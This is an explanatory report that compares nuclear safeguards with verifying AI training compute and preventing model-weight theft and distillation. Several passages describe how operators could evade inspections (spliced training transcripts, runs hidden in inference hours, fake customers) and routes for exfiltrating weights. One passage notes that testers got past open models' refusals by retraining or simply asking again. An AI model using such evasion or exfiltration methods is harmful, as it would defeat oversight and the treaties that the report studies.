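An inspector at an enrichment plant can measure the gas itself. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays at an energy that uranium-238 does not. A detector on the outside of a pipe counts these rays to measure how much uranium-235 is inside, and pressure and temperature sensors are used to work out the total amount of gas. The ratio of the two gives the enrichment. In January 2016 the IAEA installed a monitor of this kind at Natanz, where it continuously checked that Iran kept its product within the agreed limit of 3.67 percent.

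Plutonium also contains evidence of how it was produced. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up alongside the plutonium-239. A small sample therefore shows roughly how long the fuel was in the reactor and whether the plutonium is weapons-grade.

In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology feared that inspectors would learn its design, which enrichment companies protected as a trade secret. In 1983 they agreed on a compromise with the IAEA. Inspectors may follow an agreed route through the centrifuge halls to check whether anyone has rearranged the pipework to make highly enriched uranium. They may enter within two hours of asking, which is too little time for the operator to put the pipes back.

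Unlike work with uranium, a finished training run leaves no residue, and the next job overwrites the chips' memory, so inspectors would have to create a record of what the chips computed. The same rack can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

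### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could supply such a record:

- security features inside the AI chips that log what the chips do
- taps on the cables that carry data between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with re-running samples of the declared work
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

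Each layer could in principle check compliance by itself, so verification could still work if one layer failed. But all the technical layers need more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until that research makes substantial progress.

The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini named 1,254, and any of them might notice that a declaration was false. To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send many employees on visits of equal length to an office the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who talked. A government could still confine a secret project to a few loyal people who know only their own part. That gets easier as AI does more of the engineering, because fewer people have to know.

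### Replaying part of a training run

Shavit's scheme is the most developed proposal for reconstructing what a chip did. It works in five steps.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software briefly freezes it and copies the part of the model's weights that it holds. The software also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single weight, and stores it where the owner cannot edit it.
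2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of these files.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that those weights came from. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspectors start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results.
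5. If the results match, the inspectors can rely on the transcript to tell them how much computation the run used, what data went in, and whether the model breaks a rule.

The scheme relies on training being nearly repeatable. Training again from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, produces the same model apart from small differences that the hardware introduces. It should be very hard to invent a false training history that ends in exactly the recorded weights.

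Replaying a whole run would take as much computation as the run itself, so inspectors would replay only a sample of it. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints during a 10^26 FLOP run, repeating five of the intervals between them would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about two weeks on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization.

Checking five intervals is enough to expose a transcript that is entirely false. But if a cheat has spliced together the records of two different runs, the only flaw is at the join, and checking five intervals out of 1,000 has a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore want to run tests that need little computation on every interval. One test detects sudden jumps in the weights. Another checks whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the text it was supposedly just trained on, because models retain recent training data best.

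Nobody has proved that such tests catch every forgery, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. Forgery becomes much harder if the developer has to commit to its data and settings before training starts, because it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. Committing in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training.

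A more basic gap is that the chip's software cannot reliably distinguish a training run from a climate simulation. Until it can, Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor. If 32,000 H100s were exempt, they would be enough for a whole reference run.

### Power and network measurements

The chips in a large training run work in step, so power use and network traffic rise and fall together across the cluster. Traffic from customers follows demand and is less regular. Ansari reports that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model.

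The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are. Operators sometimes disguise their workloads unintentionally, by smoothing out swings in power use to protect the electricity grid. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of its computation is inference. Baker and colleagues consider a simple division into training and inference too coarse for most rules, but useful as a supplement.

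They put more weight on what they call compute accounting. Inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active and subtract the hours that the declared jobs needed. The remaining hours are unexplained, like material unaccounted for in a plutonium plant. But power use is an imprecise measure of operations, because a chip may achieve anything from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak, depending on the job and the quality of the code.

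Network taps would show more, but they could keep only a random sample of the traffic. A cable between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The links between chips inside a server are roughly ten times as fast, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Working back from sampled traffic to the program that produced it is also an unsolved problem.

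### Chips that report on themselves

The best place to observe a chip's computations is on the chip itself. A chip could use the same kind of secret key that proves its identity to sign a certificate stating that a certain model came from certain code and data. An owner might throw away an embarrassing certificate, so the chip would also count the certificates it issues and store the count in memory that only its own protected software can change.

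Nvidia's H100 chip already has some of the features needed to check what a data center is computing. Its protected mode hides a customer's code and data even from the machine's owner, and the chip can sign evidence about the software it is running. Ansari notes that this mode works for bounded jobs on one chip, whereas a frontier run spans thousands. The H100 also counts its own operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

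A counter that resists tampering by the chip's owner would need new circuits. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand of these blocks would use less than half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But Ansari doubts that blocks so small have room for the defenses they need, such as circuits that hide their secret key from someone who measures the chip's power use.

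The security record of similar features is discouraging. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### What exists and what would take years

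Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, including some that bear on what a declared site is computing.

| Method | Readiness in Ansari's survey | Weakness against a determined state |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | The state may control the company that keeps them |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
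| Telling training from other work | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguise |
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | Inspectors cannot watch continuously |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work among companies |
| Operation counters on the chip | Needs research | The owner has the chip in hand |
| Signed reports on whole training runs | Needs research | Flaws in the chip's protected area |
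| Training records that inspectors can replay | Needs research | Forged transcripts |
| A separate guard processor in a sealed case | Needs research | Early versions may be insecure |
| Joint cryptographic approval of each run | Speculative | No prototype exists |

The methods that work today mostly depend on an honest operator, and those designed for a dishonest one are not yet usable. The methods in the upper half of the table may be enough for a domestic regulator that can punish a company for lying, but a treaty between rivals needs those in the lower half.

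Ansari also considers who might attack the hardware. A company that wants to evade a reporting rule would mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can stop much of that. A well-funded criminal group could also disrupt a chip's checks with carefully timed voltage changes. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam. Even a state could hardly do that to thousands of chips one by one, but it could plant a hidden flaw at the factory that every chip would carry.

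Ansari concludes that it is enough for tampering with a chip to leave evidence that a later inspection can find, as with the IAEA's seals. The chip doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with. This argument is persuasive for chips that a country buys abroad, but weaker for chips it designs and makes itself, because a flaw in the original design leaves no signs of tampering. Inspectors would have to compare a sample of finished chips, layer by layer, with plans that the manufacturer would be reluctant to share, or fall back on measurements from outside the chip.

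### Hiding the secret while confirming the fact

Any of these methods may require inspectors to run tests on a developer's weights and data, which developers are especially reluctant to reveal. Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem. To verify a treaty on dismantling warheads, inspectors need proof that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals the warhead's design.

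An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only the conclusion. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing one for weapons plutonium. Its detectors would measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 and estimate the mass, but inspectors would see only a green light if both met the agreed values and a red light otherwise. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

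Both sides have to trust the device. The warhead's owner fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a pass. A common remedy is to build several identical copies and let each side pick some at random to take apart. Simple hardware also helps. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier using a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, which is easier to examine than a modern chip and dates from long before anyone had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose. No treaty has yet put a warhead information barrier into routine use.

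The AI equivalent is a trusted cluster, a small data center where inspectors could replay training or test a model. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and guard the machines, while the developer controls the building. To keep the models inside, the developer searches people on their way out, blocks radio signals and monitors the single data line used to send out the inspection results.

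One difference is how much hardware each side has to trust. Nobody can check an H100 by eye, because it has more than 20 million times as many transistors as Kütt and Glaser's processor. Inspectors who distrust the developer's chips would prefer to replay the training on their own chips. But training results differ slightly between kinds of chip, and an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that simulating one kind exactly on another could take about 10,000 times as much computing.

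This check is also harder to automate. Whether plutonium is weapons-grade depends on fixed physics, so engineers can build the test once. AI developers change their methods every few months, and an automatic test that worked on last year's training code may fail on this year's. Human auditors could adapt, but they would learn secrets as they worked. Baker and colleagues mention that auditors could volunteer to be physically isolated, an idea they credit to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). AI auditors are another option because their memory can be wiped afterwards, but both sides would have to trust them.

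### Cryptographic proof

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the trusted room. They let a developer prove to anyone that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In principle, the developer could publish a short proof that a model came from a training run below the threshold, and anyone could check it on a laptop in seconds.

The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. A graphics chip performs such a step in a few milliseconds, so the proof took very roughly 300,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving one step in every 100,000 of a large run would take about three times as long as the run itself. Shavit had already ruled out proofs for large-scale training because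 of this kind of overhead. Proving would have to become many thousands of times faster before a developer could prove a whole run.

Proof that a developer ran one computation also doesn't show that it ran no others, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the site's computing.

### One cluster over 90 days

Consider a declared site with 100,000 H100s under a rule that forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days the site has 216 million chip-hours (100,000 chips times 2,160 hours). A forbidden run at 40 percent utilization needs 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for the whole period. Suppose the owner declares the following.

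| Declared use | Chip-hours | What inspectors would test |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 130 million | Whether a random sample of stored requests gives the same answers again |
| One training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 42 million | Whether replayed intervals match, and whether the starting weights were random |
| Small experiments | 30 million | Whether any experiment continues from the weights of another |
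| Idle or under repair | 14 million | Whether power meters show idle chips |

Inspectors first count the chips, because the declared total of chip-hours is meaningless if the owner has another 20,000 chips hidden. They then check the large training run. For a model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion fragments of text, the usual formula of six operations per weight per fragment gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, that should take 42 million chip-hours, which matches the declaration. If the owner instead claimed 60 million because its code was slow, the inspectors would credit it with 42 million and treat the other 18 million as unexplained. This makes it harder to hide other work by claiming inefficiency, but it also penalizes honest companies with slow code.

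The starting weights matter because a developer can disguise a long run as several short ones. If this run had started from a model already trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the limit.

The owner could hide a forbidden run most easily in the 130 million hours of customer service. It could invent customers, count the same answers twice, or claim to have used a larger model than it did. Rerunning a sample of requests would expose a false claim about model size. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could reproduce a model's answers exactly if the developer recorded the model's random choices and used whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences. Fake customers are harder to detect because their requests produce real answers. But answering them takes chip time, so they free none for a forbidden run unless the owner can overstate how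 much computing the answers needed.

Inspectors have to account for enough of the site's chip-hours that the forbidden run could not fit in the rest. At 40 percent utilization, the run takes 32 percent of the site's time. A developer that reached 60 percent utilization would need only 21 percent of the time, or about 11 percent with faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the inspectors have to account for around 90 percent of the chip-hours. At a site with a million H100s, the same run would take between 1 and 3 percent of the time, and they would have to account for 99 percent. The larger the site, the smaller the share that can go unexplained, as with plutonium at the Rokkasho plant. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is even harder to catch. It usually takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to Ansari, and would fit within the unexplained share at either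 site.

Shavit's snapshots would provide a separate check that doesn't depend on adding up hours. Shavit cautiously assumes that a cheat uses chips at their full peak, in which case the forbidden run needs only 12,900 of the 100,000. In its last 45 days, any snapshot from those chips would show a run that had already passed 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip that takes snapshots every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of recording at least one in a month. If inspectors examine 18 random chips during those 45 days, the chance that they all miss the run is

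(1 − 0.129 × 0.95)^18 ≈ 0.10.

Checking eighteen chips would therefore give a 90 percent chance of detection. For a world stock of 50 million H100e, the same calculation gives about 76,000 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 76 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021. The staffing is feasible, but the logging software on the chips and a reliable way to test the transcripts are still missing.

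### The same chips with a different user

An owner can comply with every rule on chips and still let someone in another country use them over a network, which is called remote access. Alibaba, for example, could use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia by renting them from Megaspeed. A registry would list those chips correctly, and a location check would confirm that they were where they were supposed to be.

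An electricity company can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, much as a customer can rent chips. But the chip customer receives a file, while the uranium travels in steel cylinders that weigh tonnes and both countries report the shipment, so enrichment leaves more evidence.

Cloud companies could be required to check their customers' identities, much as banks have to find out who really owns an account. Ansari rates such rules as near-term because each company could apply them with existing methods. A company could also add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a threshold, without reading any of the customer's data. But companies don't see each other's records. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organization RAND in which a developer hides a run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the size of the 2022 language model BLOOM, as 58 separate jobs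 of 10^22 FLOP each.

The United States now regulates remote access directly, through a rule in force since November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rented chips seem to matter a great deal to Chinese developers. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips entirely.

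The rule closes a large gap in export controls, but it does little to verify what anyone computes. It applies according to who the customer is, so it covers a Chinese company's harmless translation service but not a forbidden training run by a customer with no link to China. It also gives Chinese developers a reason to rent chips through front companies, as smugglers already do to buy them. Enforcing a treaty that limited training itself would require knowing both who was using the chips and what they were running.

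### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers object that verification would expose their most valuable property. The usual solution is to limit how much information can leave the trusted cluster. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits. If the cluster released only a one-bit, yes-or-no verdict each day, it would release fewer than 4,000 bits in ten years, far too few to carry the weights. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

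That reply works less well for algorithms than for weights. Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm, and inspectors who find something suspicious will want more than one bit of information. Under the nuclear compromise of 1983, inspectors could look for rearranged pipes without learning how the centrifuges worked inside, but AI inspectors often need to check the same code that the developer wants to keep secret.

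Monitoring equipment could also be used for spying or sabotage. For example, a foreign tap on a data center's network would be a good place to hide a listening device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, take apart randomly chosen devices to check them, and keep the devices off the internet. Inspectors would then collect the readings in person, as the IAEA does with some of its cameras.

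Replaying a sample of requests requires storing them. Storage costs only around 0.01 percent as much as answering the requests, but customers also object to it because the requests may include medical records or government secrets. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep nothing. Baker and colleagues propose keeping data for only a few days, storing it in the customer's own country, or letting large customers hold their own logs. These measures reduce the risk, but a customer who was promised no storage would still lose some protection.

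Ansari regards the conflict between privacy and verification as permanent, because the two cannot both be perfect. Shavit limits the loss of privacy by monitoring only data-center chips, not personal computers, and Baker and colleagues consider only uses that occupy thousands of chips for months. These limits protect most people and businesses, but they leave the burden on the few companies with the most to lose, which would have to keep hundreds of checkpoints from every large training run until inspectors had finished with them. Each checkpoint is a full copy of the model, so a thief would need to steal only one.

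## Preventing trained models from being copied

To steal plutonium, someone has to get into a guarded building, pick up the metal and carry it away. Governments have spent decades making each of those steps slow and noticeable. Their methods rely on plutonium being a physical object, so only some of them help protect a trained model, which is a file.

### Guarding nuclear material

The IAEA recommends the strictest protection for any stock of at least 2 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235. Both amounts are well below a significant quantity. A site keeps such material in a vault inside a fenced and patrolled area. Nobody may enter the vault alone, so an employee would need an accomplice to steal material. Radiation detectors at the exits check everyone who leaves.

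The designers of these systems compare how long a thief needs after the alarm with how long guards take to arrive. If a sensor at the fence raises the alarm and the thief then needs ten minutes to get through the remaining doors and walls, guards who arrive within seven minutes are in time. If they need fifteen, the site has to add barriers or move its sensors further out.

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached a building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on its outer wall before a guard confronted them. The alarms and guards had failed, but the uranium was still behind thick concrete.

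Stealing nuclear material also leaves a shortfall that a careful enough measurement could find, even when the thief hides it among processing losses, as the engineer at Podolsk did. Copying a model leaves nothing missing, so an AI company has to notice the copying while it is happening or find traces later in computer logs, which a competent intruder will try to erase.

### How fast a model can leave

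A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, is a file of 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. Many data centers have network links that carry 10 gigabits a second. At full speed, such a link transfers the file in

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes.

Real files vary in size because developers store weights at different precisions. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits per weight. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

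| File | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 12.4 hours |

A company can slow the copying of a model by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold its weights. The limit can be low because answers to customers contain little data. If two servers together write 5,000 fragments of text a second, at about 4 bytes each, they need to send only 20 kilobytes a second. At that speed, copying a terabyte of weights would take 19 months. Anthropic announced a control of this kind in May 2025.

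A limit on outgoing data has to apply to each small group of machines, because a thief could hide a whole model in a large company's total traffic. A company whose models write a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 terabytes of answers daily. Engineers also need a faster route for moving model weights to new data centers, and a thief can try to use it.

A copied model is useful only to someone who can run it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte takes 13 of them. Two ordinary servers with eight chips each are enough, with some memory left over for running the model. At $30,000 a chip, the 16 chips cost $480,000. Kimi K3 needs 20 chips, or three servers. 问舟 points out that someone who can download such a model is still far from able to run it at home, because no single consumer machine could hold it. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could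 run it.

The reference training run used 32,000 H100s for 90 days, but running the finished model takes only about 16. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, so two eight-chip H100 servers would fall just outside its rules.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can copy a model without stealing it if its developer publishes the weights. Three large open-weight models came out within about six weeks in late 2026. The French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights, in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on November 4 for anyone to run independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Amazon released its Ergo model on December 1.

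The United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors abroad with highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, then spent decades bringing much of it back. A developer that regrets publishing a model can take down its own download page, but it can't recall the copies others have made.

How much these releases matter depends on how good the models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights were released, and the gap will keep growing until someone releases a better open model.

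Open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat larger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models in the summer of 2026 and found them 4 to 7 months behind (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, put the gap at 6 to 7 months.

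| Measure | Best open model | Gap to the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| The same, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Various | 4 months |
| Hacking tests, summer 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

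Single tests can be misleading. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But 问舟 reports that the model came thirteenth in a ranking based on how well models served real users. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is wider.

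It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking during most of 2025 and a smaller one in 2026, but Epoch's later figure is closer to the old range. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it was released in 2024. Overall, abilities that only a few companies offer today will probably be free to download in three to seven months.

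AISI describes that interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. After a model is published, its training to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because users can train the refusals away. AISI's testers did not need to retrain the models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again.

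Hardware controls can still limit open release. Kimi K3's developer had to train it on a large cluster before releasing it, so a treaty that limited training would also limit which models anyone could publish. Open release is also the easiest kind of spread to detect, since publishers want people to find their models.

### Stealing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. These levels are the usual standard for protecting closed models.

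| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Their typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
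| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Most of the measures for RAND's lower security levels are ordinary good practice, such as keeping weights in few places and letting few employees read them. The measures for the higher levels interfere with daily work. At security level 5 (SL5), a company would keep the weights on isolated networks and inspect its hardware for tampering. RAND did not think AI companies could reach SL5 without help from government security agencies.

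Companies have said little publicly about which security level they have reached. The protections Anthropic announced in May 2025, including its limit on outgoing data, were meant to stop most criminals and corporate spies but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but does not prescribe a security level.

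Companies run many copies of their models, which makes the weights harder to protect. Each pair of servers (16 H100s) running a trillion-weight model needs a full copy in memory, so a service with 160,000 H100s holds about 10,000 copies. Unlike plutonium, which a state can keep in a handful of vaults, the weights have to be spread over many data centers, some abroad and some owned by other companies.

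In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that another tenant or a technician in a data center could plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered one. In more than 90 percent of public data centers, several tenants rent racks in the same building, and short-term contractors often swap out servers. A U.S. rule issued in January 2025 would have required companies to store model weights on servers separate from other companies' data, but it has effectively been abandoned.

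Stealing through an insider is even simpler. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he pasted the contents of Google files into a note-taking program, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account over about a year. Those files described chips and data center software, not model weights, but copying them left Google's originals in place.

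Model weights have leaked through people with permission to use them. Someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's older models. Nobody knows how many thefts have gone undetected, and a government that stole a rival's best model would gain most by using it in secret.

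Protected modes like the H100's may eventually help, but so far they suit only small jobs. Gomes cites tests showing that most such protection still runs on general-purpose processors, which ran DeepSeek's models about 12 times slower on average than graphics chips did.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning steps. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it reported that much smaller open models became far better at mathematics after training on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1.

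Five billion fragments of text take up only about 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the size of a trillion-weight model, and would cost $250,000 at $50 per million fragments. A limit on outgoing traffic does not stop the data from leaving, because they leave as ordinary paid answers.

American officials say that Chinese companies distill American AI models on an industrial scale. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of fragments over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around geographic restrictions through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations," and switched automatically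 to another route when an American company blocked one.

China rejected the advisory within a day or two. Its commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral, common technique, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. It mostly defended the practice and did little to deny that it took place. The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears, Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

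Several companies support the basic accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints earlier in the year. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, and that Google found similar attempts against its Gemini models. These companies compete with the accused, but only they can see the traffic.

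The agencies' stronger claim is that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Some of the details in the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models. But R1 dates from January 2025 (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*), and both American models came out more than six months later. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download.

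The amount of data also suggests that it played a more limited role. Developers pretrain large models on tens of trillions of fragments, thousands of times more than the billions in the advisory. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka, Fable 5 became available in early June, and Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. Seven weeks is too short to pretrain a model of that size, so the data could have shaped only the later stages of training. Those stages strongly affect how useful a model is, but Moonshot still had to pretrain K3 on its own or rented chips.

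An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Axios reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled abilities might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation. The gap between American and Chinese models did not widen over the following months, so either detection has not improved enough or Chinese developers depend on distillation less than Washington thinks.

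The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

Distillation also weakens thresholds based on training compute, because the new model's total leaves out the compute used to train the model it learned from. Ansari observes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to stay below a threshold.

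### What chips still limit

The best argument for keeping chip controls after a model's weights have spread is that the controls still limit how many copies anyone can run at once.

Most large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which affects how many chips they need. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 896 groups of weights, or experts, in each mixture-of-experts layer, and the model selects 16 of them for each fragment of text. Each fragment uses only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, but all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory because the next fragment may need different experts. The memory needed to hold them therefore sets the minimum number of chips, and the number of weights used per fragment determines how much text each chip can process.

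Suppose again that two servers running a trillion-weight model write 5,000 fragments a second. An AI agent, a model that works through a many-step task by itself, might use 50 a second, so the two servers could run 100 agents at once.

| Agents at once | H100s | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.02 MW |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 2 MW |
| 1 million | 160,000 | 225 MW |

A site running a million agents would be one of the world's larger data centers and easy to see from orbit. But a site running ten thousand would use well under 10 megawatts, the level below which satellite searches become unreliable.

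Commercial services also show how much hardware popular models need. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion fragments a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each fragment. If Kimi K3 handled all that text from scratch, it would need

40 × 10^12 × 2 × 104 × 10^9 ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day,

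or about 240,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization. The true number must be far lower, because many customers choose smaller models and a server can reuse its work on text it has already read. But nobody could run such a business from a few hidden racks.

Whether this limit helps depends on the harm. Some harms, such as reading a whole population's private messages, require fresh computation for every victim or every hour of work. If a billion people each wrote 5,000 fragments a day, reading them all with a model like Kimi K3 would take about 30,000 H100s. It takes a similar amount of computation to hold personal conversations with millions of voters, replace a large workforce, or use thousands of agents to develop the next generation of AI.

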